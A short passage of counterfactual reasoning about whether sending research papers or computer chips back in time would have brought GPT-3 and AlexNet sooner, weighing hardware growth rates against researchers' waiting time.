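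The papers would have brought the hardware sooner if people had believed them and spent more on it. When hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, spending a hundred times as much saves more than eleven years, enough to cover the whole wait. If nobody had believed the papers, they would have saved much less time. The chips would have brought the ideas sooner if researchers had been held up waiting to run experiments, but nobody has measured how long they waited. If such waiting took up half of the nine years, the Transformer would have come in about 2012. For GPT-3, the papers therefore look like the better gift, provided that someone with enough money believed them.

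For AlexNet the chips win easily, because researchers in 2008 already knew its main method.
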